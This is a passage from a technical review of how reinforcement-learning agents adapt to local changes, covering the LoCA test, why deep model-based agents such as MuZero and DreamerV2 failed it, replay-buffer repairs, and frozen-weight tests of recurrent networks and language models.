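Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues also say that an agent can't adapt in this way without an internal world model. The successor representation, the table M of expected future visits, is a good test case for that claim because it passed the simple reward test at S without a one-step model.

Suppose an agent has learned M in the corridor by the end of phase 1, while following the best policy for task A. From the middle cell, T1 and T2 are both 12 steps away. If the agent first steps toward T1 and then follows its policy, it arrives after 12 steps, so the entry for T1 is 0.97¹² = 0.694. If it first steps toward T2, its policy turns it around and it arrives at T1 after 14 steps, so the entry for T1 is 0.97¹⁴ = 0.653. Both rows have a 0 for T2.

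| First step from the middle | Visits to T1 in M | Visits to T2 in M | Value in task A | Value from M in task B | Correct value in task B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toward T1 | 0.694 | 0 | 2.78 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Toward T2 | 0.653 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.65 | 1.39 |

In phase 2 the agent learns that T1 gives a reward of 1 and corrects its estimate immediately. But this correction multiplies both values by a quarter, so their order doesn't change. The agent's reward estimate for T2 is still 2, but it multiplies this by zero expected visits. It keeps walking to T1 from every cell except the one next to T2, where one step takes it into T2. Occasional random steps during training barely help. If one step in twenty goes the wrong way, the chance of drifting from the middle to T2 is less than one in a trillion.

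In the small environment, a single right turn at S always took the agent to Y, so the row for that turn already included the visit to Y. In the corridor, a step toward T2 doesn't take the agent to T2, because the old policy walks it back. To benefit from the changed reward, the agent would need to choose differently at a dozen consecutive cells. So although LoCA changes only a reward, it tests policy revaluation for this agent.

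The result is different if the agent learned M while walking at random. A random walk takes a long time to reach a terminal, so the expected discounted visits to a terminal shrink by a factor of about 0.78 per cell of distance, instead of 0.97, but both terminals still have nonzero entries. If the agent always steps to the neighboring cell with the higher computed value, in task A it heads for T1 from the 13 cells nearest T1 and for T2 from the other ten. After the reward at T1 drops, it heads for T1 from only the nearest ten cells and for T2 from the other 13.

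From the middle cell, this agent goes to T1 before the change and to T2 after it, so it would have a LoCA regret of 0 in the 2020 version. In the 2022 version it collects about 91% of the optimal return in both phases (leaving out the T1-zone), which is near optimal by the standards Wan and colleagues used to choose settings. It stores no record of which state follows which action and does no search. The claim that such adaptation is impossible without a world model is therefore true only if a table of expected visits counts as a world model.

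## Why deep model-based agents failed and what repaired them

A planner with a tabular world model had a LoCA regret of zero on the grid. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers ran the test on three deep agents whose world models are neural networks, MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2, and none adapted fully. Two of the four causes lie in how an agent plans and affect tabular agents too. The other two lie in how a neural network learns from stored experience, and they were harder to repair.

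### MuZero on Mountain Car

MuZero, a DeepMind agent for board games and Atari games, learns a network that predicts the reward and the next hidden state from an action and the current hidden state (a summary of recent observations). Before every move, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences, concentrates on the promising ones, and uses a learned value to estimate the future reward beyond the end of each sequence.

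Van Seijen and colleagues trained MuZero on their two-terminal Mountain Car and compared it with the model-free learner Sarsa(0.9). They varied how many steps MuZero unrolls its model during training and how much noise it adds at the root of each search. The noise makes MuZero consider actions its current policy would neglect. The regrets are in thousands of training steps.

| Agent | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
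|---|---|---|
| Sarsa(0.9) | 12.55 | 7.30 |
| MuZero, 3 steps, noise 0.1 | 20.86 | 5.93 |
| MuZero, 3 steps, noise 0.2 | 15.21 | 2.24 |
| MuZero, 3 steps, noise 0.4 | 19.42 | 4.35 |
| MuZero, 5 steps, noise 0.1 | 14.45 | 6.12 |
| MuZero, 5 steps, noise 0.2 | 12.16 | 2.46 |
| MuZero, 5 steps, noise 0.4 | 13.57 | 4.66 |

At its best setting, MuZero needed 2,240 more steps after the local change, less than a third of what Sarsa needed. It beat Sarsa at all six settings, although at five of them it learned the task more slowly from scratch, so it carried over something useful from the first two phases. But an ideal planner would have needed no extra steps, and Mountain Car has only two state variables, position and velocity. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 simulations per move made little difference.

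From the region between the terminals, the car needs roughly 80 to 120 steps to reach either one. Each simulation adds one node to the tree, so a search with 50 simulations reaches at most 50 steps ahead, and usually far fewer. MuZero's choice in that region therefore depends on the learned values at the edge of its tree.

Wan and colleagues explain that those values stay wrong because of MuZero's replay buffer, which stores each step with the value that the search computed at the time. When MuZero later retrains the value of an old state, the target is the discounted sum of the next n rewards plus the stored value of the state n steps later. In phase 2 every new record comes from the T1-zone, so the records from everywhere else still contain values from when T1 gave a reward of 4. Retraining on them only reproduces the old values.

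### Values that change only where the agent is

The tabular agent that updated only the value of its current state is the simplest example of this problem. It collected less reward than Sarsa in phase 2 because it mostly moved back and forth.

For example, if the T1-zone in the 25-cell corridor is the three cells nearest T1, the agent corrects the values of only those three cells during phase 2.

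| Steps from T1 | 3 (in the T1-zone) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the end of phase 1 | 3.65 | 3.54 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Value at the end of phase 2 | 0.91 | 3.54 | 3.43 | 3.33 |
| Correct value in task B | 0.91 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.16 |

In a test, the agent looks one step ahead with its model and moves to the neighboring cell with the higher value. At four steps from T1, entering the zone is worth 0.97 × 0.91 = 0.89 and backing away is worth 0.97 × 3.43 = 3.33, so it backs away. At five steps from T1, moving toward T1 is worth 0.97 × 3.54 = 3.43 and moving away is worth 0.97 × 3.33 = 3.23, so it turns around. It paces between these two cells until the episode ends and collects no reward. The Sarsa agent has learned nothing new about these cells either, but its old values consistently favor moving toward T1, so it walks there and collects a reward of 1.

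In a table the repair is easy: the agent that updated randomly chosen states instead did adapt.

### Models that depend on the old policy

Some world models predict several steps ahead from a single action. For example, a model may learn where the agent was two steps after taking an action, when the policy the agent had at the time chose the second step.

In the corridor, the policy at the end of phase 1 walks toward T1. The two-step model therefore predicts that a step toward T1 puts the agent two cells closer to T1, and that a step toward T2 puts it back where it started, because the policy immediately turns around. Except right next to T2, no action in this model brings the agent closer to T2, so no amount of planning with it can find a route there. The successor representation failed in the corridor for the same reason.

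Van Seijen and colleagues measured the effect on the grid with three tabular agents that differed only in how far ahead their models predicted. The regrets are again in thousands of steps.

| Model | Regret from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.98 | 1.68 |
| Two steps | 40.25 | 24.87 |
| Five steps | 34.51 | 34.77 |

All three agents updated only the value of the current state, which explains why even the agent with the one-step model had some regret. Predicting further ahead helped the agents learn from scratch but made them much worse at adapting. The agent with the five-step model needed as much training after the first two phases as it did without them.

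Van Seijen and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence on the old policy also holds MuZero back. The noise results only partly support this. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.2 made the search less tied to the current policy and cut the regret by more than half, but raising it to 0.4 increased the regret again. At 0.6 and above, MuZero no longer learned the correct policy.

PlaNet was also tested because it has no value function and so should escape both problems. But it never learned Mountain Car, probably because the sparse-reward tasks it had solved before took only 10 to 15 steps.

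### PlaNet and DreamerV2 on a robot arm

Wan and colleagues therefore moved to a task that PlaNet could learn. In Reacher, an agent controls an arm made of two connected bars and must put its tip on a target. It sees only a 64 by 64 pixel color image of the scene. The researchers placed two targets in opposite corners and put the one-way passage around one of them, T1. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the agent earns the reward for each step the tip is on a target.

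PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn similar recurrent world models that predict rewards and future images, but they plan differently. PlaNet plans when it acts. It simulates many candidate action sequences with its world model, keeps the best, samples new candidates near those, and repeats. Wan and colleagues used a 50-step planning horizon, 4,000 candidates and 25 rounds because some runs with weaker settings had got stuck in phase 1. DreamerV2 plans in the background, using sequences simulated by its world model to train a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic). The actor then chooses actions directly.

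One version of each agent kept all its experience in the replay buffer. The other emptied the buffer at the start of each phase and refilled it with 50 episodes of random actions, an advantage that the standard test does not allow.

DreamerV2 and PlaNet both learned task A, but neither adapted in phase 2, whether it kept the buffer or emptied it. Wan and colleagues had tried 32 combinations of settings for DreamerV2 and 12 for PlaNet. The versions that kept the buffer also did badly in phase 3, even though they could practice task B everywhere. No setting brought them above 80% of the optimal return, and DreamerV2 was still going to the worse target after much longer training.

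An arm movement in this environment takes about 25 actions, well within PlaNet's 50-step search, and PlaNet has no stored values that could be out of date. This suggests that the problem was in the world models, so Wan and colleagues mapped the reward that each model predicted for every position of the arm. Agents that kept their buffers predicted too high a reward at T1, while agents that emptied them predicted the right reward at T1 but wrong rewards nearly everywhere else.

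### Old records and lost knowledge

The first error comes from stale data. A network that minimizes its squared error predicts the average of the rewards it has seen. If a share p of the records at T1 dates from phase 1, the average is

4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

The model's predicted reward at T1 falls below 2, the reward at T2, only when less than one third of the records at T1 are old. Even if 60% of them are new, the model predicts 2.2, which is still higher than the reward at T2. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues later found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer predicted about 2.5 at T1 after phase 2, which is what an even mixture of old and new records would give.

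The second error is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network that trains only on new data tends to lose what it learned earlier. The network uses the same parameters for all states, so thousands of updates on images from the T1-zone also change its predictions for T2. An agent that empties its buffer in phase 2 has no records from outside the zone to counteract this.

A large buffer causes the first problem and a small one causes the second, so Wan and colleagues looked for a size in between. They used a deep version of Dyna-Q, which learns a model from its buffer and updates action values on steps simulated with that model. They tested several buffer sizes on Mountain Car, and in some runs they drew half of each training batch from steps that had led to a reward. The best combination, a large buffer with the extra rewarding steps, still produced a poor policy. With longer training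 in phase 2, the model completely forgot the reward at T2.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested Deep Dyna-Q on an 8-by-8 grid that the agent saw as an image, with only 256 distinct states. With either of the two largest buffers (900,000 and 1.8 million records), the agent came close to the optimal return early in phase 2, then got worse. They attribute the decline to the buffer dropping its phase 1 records. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the larger buffer held the agent's entire experience. Its phase 1 records only became rarer, falling to one in six by the end, since phase 1 lasted 300,000 steps and phase 2 lasted 1.5 million. A random training batch then contains few records of T2.

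Alver and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, because a buffer can hold all the right records and still train a lopsided model if the agent samples them at random. It also means that a single test at the right moment would have classified these agents as adaptive.

### Planning from remembered states

Wan and colleagues made the first repair without neural networks, starting from linear Dyna, a 2012 method by Sutton and others. Linear Dyna describes each state by a long list of features, most of them zero, and predicts the next state's features with a linear model. It computes the value of a state as a weighted sum of that state's features.

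Their features came from tile coding, which lays several slightly shifted grids over the state space and switches on the tile in each grid that contains the current state. With five grids of 14 by 14 tiles, each state switches on 5 of 980 features. Learning about the top of the hill changes only the few weights for the tiles there, so the model's predictions for the valley stay the same. The model also learns from each step as it happens and then discards it, so no outdated rewards remain to interfere.

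The original linear Dyna still failed in phase 2 because it planned from artificial inputs with a single feature switched on, which don't resemble any real state. Wan and colleagues made one change, which was to plan from a buffer of feature vectors from states the agent has visited. The agent samples from this buffer at random, uses the current model to compute the best action's value from each sampled state, and moves the stored value toward the result.

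A planning buffer stores only states, and the up-to-date model supplies the reward and next state, so the buffer doesn't become stale as a replay buffer does. It does have to be large, because smaller buffers filled up with states from the T1-zone during phase 2, and the agent then planned only inside that zone. The best size was four million, enough for every step of the experiment.

This adaptive linear Dyna came close to the optimal return in phase 2 on Mountain Car, including when 30% or 50% of the car's moves were random. Sarsa did not adapt at any noise level.

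In one failed setting, the agent explored little (taking a random action 10% of the time) and did well in phase 2 but badly in phase 1. In most of those runs it had only ever found the valley, which is the worse terminal in task A and the better one in task B, so it looked adaptive without changing its behavior. For this reason, the 2022 version of the test also requires a near-optimal return in phase 1.

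Tile coding needs a small state space because the number of tiles grows exponentially with the number of variables. An agent that sees images needs a network, and therefore a way to choose which old records to keep.

### Forgetting only what is nearby

An ordinary replay buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full, wherever that record came from. The local-forgetting buffer of Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead deletes the oldest record near the new one. A new visit to T1 replaces an old visit to T1, and the records of T2 stay because nothing new arrives near them.

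The buffer needs a measure of what counts as near. The agent first acts at random for a while and trains a network f that turns each state into a short list of numbers. It minimizes

L = Σ ‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

where s′ is a state one action after s, and the states s̄ are random draws from elsewhere. The first term pulls states that are one action apart close together. The second pushes the random states away until their squared distances from s add up to about β, a constant. The outer sum in the first term, and the sum of the whole loss, run over many such examples. The distance between two states then roughly reflects how many actions separate them. After this the agent never changes f.

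Before storing each new step, the agent searches the buffer for records whose starting state lies within a fixed distance of the new step's starting state. If the number of these records has reached the limit, it deletes the oldest. Alver and colleagues list a limit of one for Mountain Car, so a single new visit to a spot removes the outdated reward there.

Deep Dyna-Q with a local-forgetting buffer came close to the optimal return in phase 2 on Mountain Car and on the image grid. With an ordinary buffer, it failed on Mountain Car at every buffer size. The local-forgetting buffer held about 30,000 records at the end of phase 2, while the best ordinary buffer held 4.5 million. By then, an ordinary buffer of 3 million records contained almost nothing from outside the T1-zone, because phase 2 lasted 3 million steps.

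PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single steps would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues gave these agents two buffers, one for whole trajectories and one for the states at which a training sequence may start. The agent applies local forgetting to the start states. When it deletes one, it also blanks out the reward recorded at that step, so the model no longer learns from that reward.

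With this change both agents adapted on Reacher. DreamerV2 also adapted on a harder version, in which the targets moved to new positions around a circle in every episode. The maps of DreamerV2's predicted rewards after phase 2 show the difference clearly:

| Replay buffer | Predicted reward at T1 (correct: 1) | Predicted reward at T2 (correct: 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | about 2.5 | remembered |
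| Small, ordinary | about 1 | forgotten |
| Local forgetting | about 1 | remembered |

On this task, at least, changing DreamerV2's training data was enough to turn a failure into a pass, with no change to its planning or the design of its world model.

The method has several limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. Random actions must reach all the relevant states at the start, or the distance measure will be wrong for the states they miss. The researchers tested only reward changes. If a transition changes, neighboring states may stop being neighbors, and a fixed distance measure would not reflect this. The version for PlaNet and DreamerV2 also blanks out old rewards but leaves the old images and actions in the trajectories, so a model trained on them could keep learning a route that no longer exists. Reaching a target in Reacher takes about 25 actions, and longer tasks require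 more planning from DreamerV2.

### A separate model for each region

Alver and colleagues instead split the model itself. In the simple version of their partial models, the agent keeps several world models, each of which has its own buffer and covers one part of the state space.

The agent divides the states into parts using data from a period of random exploration. It trains a network that places states with similar rewards close together, then clusters them with a standard algorithm. In every run it found three parts: T1, T2 and everything else. It also trains a classifier to detect unfamiliar state-reward pairs. When the reward at T1 changes from 4 to 1, the classifier flags it, and the agent clears the buffer for that part and retrains only that part's model. The value function continues to learn equally from all the models, so the many new records at T1 cannot displace learning about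 T2.

Keeping three full models tripled the memory and computing time. The scalable version uses a single network with one reward output per part, and it needed about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. After a change, it freezes the network except for the affected part's reward output.

Both versions adapted on Mountain Car and the image grid with deep Dyna-Q, and the scalable version also adapted on Reacher with PlaNet and Dreamer. In each case, adaptation was faster than with a local-forgetting buffer in the same agent. The 2022 test's verdicts do not reflect this difference in speed.

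The ranking was similar on the two harder setups: LoCA1, which makes all rewards noisy, and LoCA2, which also makes the T1-zone slippery in phase 2. The scalable agent cannot learn that the zone has become slippery, because it freezes the part of its network that predicts the next state. It still passes LoCA2 because the best policy outside the zone stays the same, so passing does not show that an agent has learned the changed transitions.

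The method also suits LoCA unusually well. The environment has three levels of reward, 4, 2 and 0, and the agent divides the states by reward, which is exactly the division it needs. Alver and colleagues acknowledge that they assume good initial exploration and a useful measure of similarity between states. If rewards vary smoothly, or if a route changes but the rewards do not, it is unclear how the agent would divide the states or what would trigger the classifier.

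### Newer world models

DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, appeared in 2023, followed by TD-MPC2, another widely used model-based agent. As of December 2026, there seem to be no published LoCA results for either. Alver and colleagues cite DreamerV3 but took their Dreamer baselines from the 2023 experiments, which used DreamerV2. The failures described above were therefore found in agents from 2019 to 2021, and nobody has shown whether their successors share them.

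Researchers have tested whether newer agents recover from sudden changes to the physics of a whole environment. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained DreamerV3 to make a simulated two-legged figure walk, then doubled gravity or halved the strength of its motors. With its full replay buffer, the agent never recovered in the 90,000 frames that followed. After the gravity change, its average return over the last 60,000 frames was 256, against 459 for a copy that cut its buffer to the newest 10,000 steps. The result reversed when gravity rose to only one and a half times its normal strength. The agent with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, close to its level before the change, while the one that had deleted its old data leveled off at about 716.

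Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, then compared the two policies for the buffer under several kinds of change. These are the average returns of DreamerV3 on the same walking task:

| Change | Keep all records | Keep the newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently at half strength | 177 | 323 |
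| One motor permanently disabled | 232 | 404 |
| Motor strength alternates every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

They explain the pattern with a small calculation. Suppose an agent estimates a single number from N noisy records, of which a share ρ is out of date by an amount M. Keeping only the newest w records lowers the stale share to ρ_w. The smaller buffer gives a better estimate when

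(ρ² − ρ_w²) M² > σ² (1/w − 1/N)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The left side is the error that deletion removes, and the right side is the precision that the agent loses by having fewer records. Large changes favor deletion and small ones don't.

The formula also shows why LoCA is hard for an agent with an ordinary buffer. Old records at T1 do harm because the reward there is out of date by 3, but everywhere else M is 0 and deleting records only loses information. No single age cutoff works for both cases, so the successful repairs treat regions differently.

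How much old data hurts performance also depends on the agent. TD-MPC2 kept a return of nearly 800 after one motor stopped working, even with all its old data, and deleting that data made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues did not test TD-MPC2 on a change that the agent could observe in only one place.

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026), DreamerV3 monitors its own prediction errors and starts retraining when they jump, using only data from after the change. A simulated four-legged robot with weakened leg motors needed about 5,000 steps on average to walk steadily again. A model car needed about 10,000 steps, or eight minutes, to drive stably after moving from simulation to a real track. These experiments resemble phase 3 of LoCA more than phase 2, because the physics changes everywhere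 and the agent keeps practicing the whole task, so it can relearn by trial and error. This recovery is useful to a robot's owner, but an agent that replanned with a corrected model should not need thousands of steps.

Detecting a change is much easier than adapting to it. In *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, Domberg and Schildbach (2025) raised gravity by 50% while keeping a trained DreamerV3 agent unchanged. The agent's world model made larger errors as the walking figure fell, but its policy kept trying to walk as before.

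Agents can also miss local changes. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) trained DreamerV2 in a maze with deadly lava that later became safe to cross, which opened a shortcut. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut, but the model-free agent PPO and an agent that learns explicit rules did. When harmless lava instead became deadly, DreamerV2 adapted fully and PPO did not. An agent that has learned to avoid lava gets no evidence that the lava has become safe. LoCA rules out this failure by starting every episode of phase 2 beside the changed reward.

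Most repairs so far assume that a correct world model will lead to good behavior. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) tests that assumption on a Dreamer-type agent that learned several tasks in sequence and never deleted anything from its buffer. Its world model, reward predictions and critic all retained the old tasks, but its actor lost the ability to perform them. Retraining the actor by reinforcement learning on imagined experience, with the world model frozen, did not restore a lost skill in any of three runs. Training it to imitate the agent's own imagined successes restored the skill in all three, without any new steps in the environment. If the same happens after a local change, such an agent could correctly predict the new reward at T1 and still walk there.

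## Testing a trained network whose weights are frozen

Every agent in the LoCA experiments kept training after the reward changed, and the successful fixes worked by improving that training. Many systems that people want to test, including language models, have already finished training, so their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same throughout a test. A new reward or a blocked route can change their behavior only if it reaches them as input.

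### How a change can reach a finished network

Suppose a network whose only input is the current state has learned to go left at S in the small environment, where left leads to X and a reward of 4 and right leads to Y and a reward of 2. The experimenter freezes the weights, lowers the reward at X to 1 and starts the network at L a hundred times, and it moves to X each time. Back at S, the network receives the same input as before, so it computes the same output and goes left.

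A network that works like a lookup table would go left, and so would one that searches an accurate map at every step, because the reward of 4 for X is still stored in its weights. The searching network would count as an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. So when a policy trained on one fixed reward fails a revaluation test with its weights frozen, the failure is almost no evidence about whether it plans.

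Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents of this kind. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The agents saw only images of the maze and received no reward or goal as input. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. A single score per object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents that trained for another 3 million steps on a different object still favored features of the first one, even features that the second lacked. An agent can therefore pursue a goal consistently in new mazes even though it has no input that a test could use to change that goal.

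A change can reach a frozen network in four main ways:

| Route | Example | What training must have taught the network |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A sign at S shows the current reward at X | To use the sign |
| Memory | Each reward is an input, and the network's activity carries a trace of it forward | To let past rewards affect later choices |
| Stated goal | An input names the object to reach | To head for whatever the input names |
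| Prompt | A sentence tells a language model that X now pays 1 | To apply facts stated in the text |

The last column matters because a network may not use an input it receives. If X always gives a reward of 4 during training, an input with the latest reward adds no information the network needs, so the network has no reason to learn to use it. An experimenter should therefore first check that the network uses the input in an easier case, for example by changing the input to show that X now gives 1 and then offering X and Y side by side, one step away. This check serves the same purpose as the consumption test in rats.

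*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes a simple test of whether a network has adapted in its weights or in context, which is the text or other input it is currently processing. The experimenter starts a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the changed behavior disappears, it depended on the context, and if it survives, it is in the weights. Some agents write notes to themselves and read them at every start. These notes count as context, so the experimenter must remove them too. For a recurrent network, which carries its activity from one step to the next, resetting that activity serves the same purpose.

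A LoCA agent that has adapted would still go to T2 after such a reset, but a frozen network that has adapted in context would go back to T1. LoCA therefore measures whether training spreads a local change through the weights, while a frozen-weight test measures whether the network can combine new input with information already stored in its weights.

### A recurrent network that learns within an episode

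In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks with advantage actor-critic, a standard model-free algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Each training episode used a new task from the same family, and the network received its last action and reward as inputs. At test, the researchers froze the weights and reset the network's activity at the start of each episode.

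In the simplest family of tasks, the network had 100 pulls on two slot machines whose payout probabilities changed between episodes. After 20,000 training episodes, the frozen network chose better in new episodes than two standard algorithms for this problem, though not as well as the mathematically optimal method. Without the reward input, its performance fell to chance, so learning within an episode depended on that input.

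The researchers also gave the networks a version of the two-step task. Option A led to one second-stage state 75% of the time and to the other 25% of the time, and B did the reverse. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The better state changed at random between episodes of ten trials, but the transition probabilities stayed the same. Although the network had been trained with a model-free algorithm, it passed the usual test for planning when its weights were frozen, showing the planner's pattern of staying and switching.

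Wang and colleagues mention that other interpretations are possible, given Akam and colleagues' critique of the task. One that fits here is the "reward-as-cue" agent. Because the transitions were the same in every training episode, a rule such as "after a reward at pink, choose A" earned more reward on average throughout training, so the network could have learned it as a fixed habit.

A recurrent network's activity can also maintain an estimate of which state is better, as in the latent-state agent. Either way, the policy is a fixed function from histories to choices, and the network behaves differently later in the episode because its history has grown. It has learned a good habit for each kind of history, and none of these habits requires predicting where A leads.

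Such habits can be abstract. In another experiment, the network had to find out which of two pictures, neither seen in training, brought a reward. From the second trial on, it always chose the right one, whichever it had tried first. In a third experiment, one of eleven slot machines paid less than the others, but the size of its payment revealed which machine paid 5. The network pulled the informative machine first, giving up 0.85 on average on that pull, and then pulled the machine that paid 5. Because the informative machine was the same one in every episode, a fixed first move was enough to produce this behavior, even though it looks like planning to gather information.

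Akam and colleagues proposed reversing the transitions from time to time, which would make the test harder but would not remove the problem. If the transitions were reversed in half of the training episodes, the network would have to infer from its first trials which arrangement applied. But with two arrangements and two states that could be the better one, there are only four conditions, and training could teach the best choice for each. Ruling this out would require testing the network on a structure outside the training family, where a failure is hard to interpret. For example, networks that Wang and colleagues trained on pairs of slot machines with linked payout chances did worse on unlinked pairs, but that result is not evidence about planning in particular.

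*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, a 2018 paper from the same group, proposed that the brain works similarly. In this account, dopamine slowly trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex, whose activity then does the fast learning within each task. If so, an animal trained for thousands of trials on the two-step task raises the same difficulty as the network.

The planner's pattern can also depend on constraints other than the training algorithm. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) used a model-free method to train two recurrent networks of the same size together on the same inputs. Training penalized one network for complexity. It penalized the other, which chose the agent's actions, for departing from what the simpler network would have done. With some settings, the network that chose the actions showed the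 planner's pattern on the two-step task, and the simpler network showed the model-free pattern.

The same agent also developed something like an overtrained rat's habit. When the reward started to arrive whether or not the agent acted, the agent cut back more slowly the longer it had trained, because the simple network had learned the old behavior and departing from it was penalized. Here the agent was adapting through further training, so a single agent can look flexible within an episode but rigid when its weights have to change.

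### Language models on the two-step task

Researchers can test a language model without training it by putting the change in its prompt. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, turned the two-step task into a story about spaceships and added each choice and its result to the prompt before asking for the next choice. On each trip the model chose planet X or planet Y. The ship reached the chosen planet 70% of the time and otherwise went to the other one, which was the rare transition. The model then traded with one of two aliens and received either treasures or junk. In 200 runs of 20 rounds each, GPT-3 became less likely to repeat its planet choice when a rare transition led to treasures (p < 0.001) and more likely to repeat it when a rare transition led to junk (p = 0.01). Binz and Schulz interpreted this as a sign of model-based learning.

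The story also makes this pattern easy to produce because each option is named after the planet it usually leads to. Suppose the model names the planet where it last found treasures, and names the other planet after finding junk. If it chooses X, lands on Y and finds treasures, it names Y next, which counts as a switch. If it finds junk on Y, it names X, which counts as staying. This is Akam and colleagues' "reward-as-cue" strategy, and the model doesn't have to learn the transitions because the option names supply them. Binz and Schulz report that in another task GPT-3 tended to repeat options that had appeared more often in its prompt, so surface features of the text could influence its choices.

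In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 35 language models and scored how "model-based" each one was, with 0 for random choices and 1 for the average person. Larger models scored higher, and GPT-4 scored well above people. In five of the models, a prompt to reason step by step raised the score by 65% on average, and a prompt to first work out the principles behind the question raised it by 119%.

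Both prompts lead a model to write text before it chooses, and that text becomes part of its context. A model with frozen weights can therefore plan in writing, for example by noting that Y gave a high reward and that a ship sent to X rarely ends up at Y. The increase fits this explanation, but a fixed rule could also raise the score, which is based on the same pattern of staying and switching. The models in both studies are also several generations old, and their scores are a poor guide to how current reasoning models would do, because current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

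### Revaluation and detours in text and on a map

Momennejad, whose experiments showed that people cope better with new rewards than with new routes, later ran the same kinds of test on language models. Her 2023 paper with Hasanbeig and others, *Evaluating cognitive maps in large language models with CogEval*, includes tests of revaluation, detours and shortcuts. These are closer to the animal experiments than the two-step task is, because each makes a distinct change that the model must carry over to earlier choices. The paper's subtitle summarizes the result for the models of the time as "No emergent planning". *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), which cites this paper, proposes a modular architecture to help language models plan better.

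When the experimenter describes the whole environment and then the change in a prompt, the model has all the facts in its context, so a failure means that it didn't combine them. A failure doesn't necessarily mean this when the model has to learn the map of the environment in training.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers (the kind of network behind language models) on taxi rides through Manhattan. Each ride was a sequence of the start, the destination and every turn in between, and the network learned to predict the next turn. The trained networks chose a legal turn almost every time and often found the shortest route, but their route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours.

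In this test, the taxi ends up off its intended route, and the network must continue from there on the map it was trained on, with no streets closed. The test measures how well the network uses that old map. The network needs no new information about the world except its position, which it can work out from the turns in its input. This kind of detour is therefore a fairer test for a frozen network than a changed reward that it can't observe.

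Vafa and colleagues also show why a high rate of legal turns is weak evidence for a good map. Their example is a game in which two players drop disks into seven columns that hold 1,000 disks each. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. They therefore test sequences of moves. If two routes lead to the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, it should allow some continuation after only one of them. The taxi networks did badly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

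Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, reexamined the network trained on random walks and reached a different diagnosis. They argue that the network contains an accurate map and fails because it sometimes loses track of its position on that map. A comparison of the training and test rides, which doesn't require looking inside the network, supports this. Training rides started about 9 moves from their destination, while half of the test rides started 32 or more moves away. Cases where the network had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal made up 0.1% of training and 5.4% of the test.

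In the detour test, the experimenters overrode the network at each move with probability 0.75 and forced the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, which nearly always pointed away from the destination. The network made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides with this forcing, against 8.5% without it. The test both required a new route and pushed the network into long, strange rides that were rare in its training data, so either change could have caused a failure.

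A better detour test would compare the forced rides with unforced ones that are equally long and equally unusual. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution with an agent in a grid world. It first runs ordinary capability tests, since consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. It then changes the grid without making the task harder or easier.

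### Latent learning in the weights and in context

A latent learning test measures whether an agent can use information it came across while pursuing a different goal. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that networks mostly fail this test when the information is in their weights and pass when it is in their context.

Their clearest demonstration uses made-up codebooks that each map 40 input symbols to output symbols. A transformer was trained on the definitions of many codebooks and on exercises in encoding messages with them. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in an exercise. After training, the network could encode with these unpracticed pairs when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, its accuracy on those pairs was close to zero, even though it could recite the definition.

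The researchers then built a maze version of Blodgett's and Tolman's experiments. Each maze held 20 objects, and an input named the one the agent had to reach. In training, 15 of the objects served as targets. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to reach them in that maze. Some agents learned from images by reinforcement learning, and others learned to imitate the best routes in mazes drawn with text characters. During training, the agents also had to reproduce what they observed, so they couldn't ignore the objects that weren't targets.

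When the target was one of the five, the agents did much worse than on the trained objects, and some of their successes came from wandering until the object came into view. This failure is more informative than that of a policy with one fixed goal, because these agents had a goal input and used it well for the other 15 objects. They had passed the target before, but their weights did not contain its location in a form that the goal input could use.

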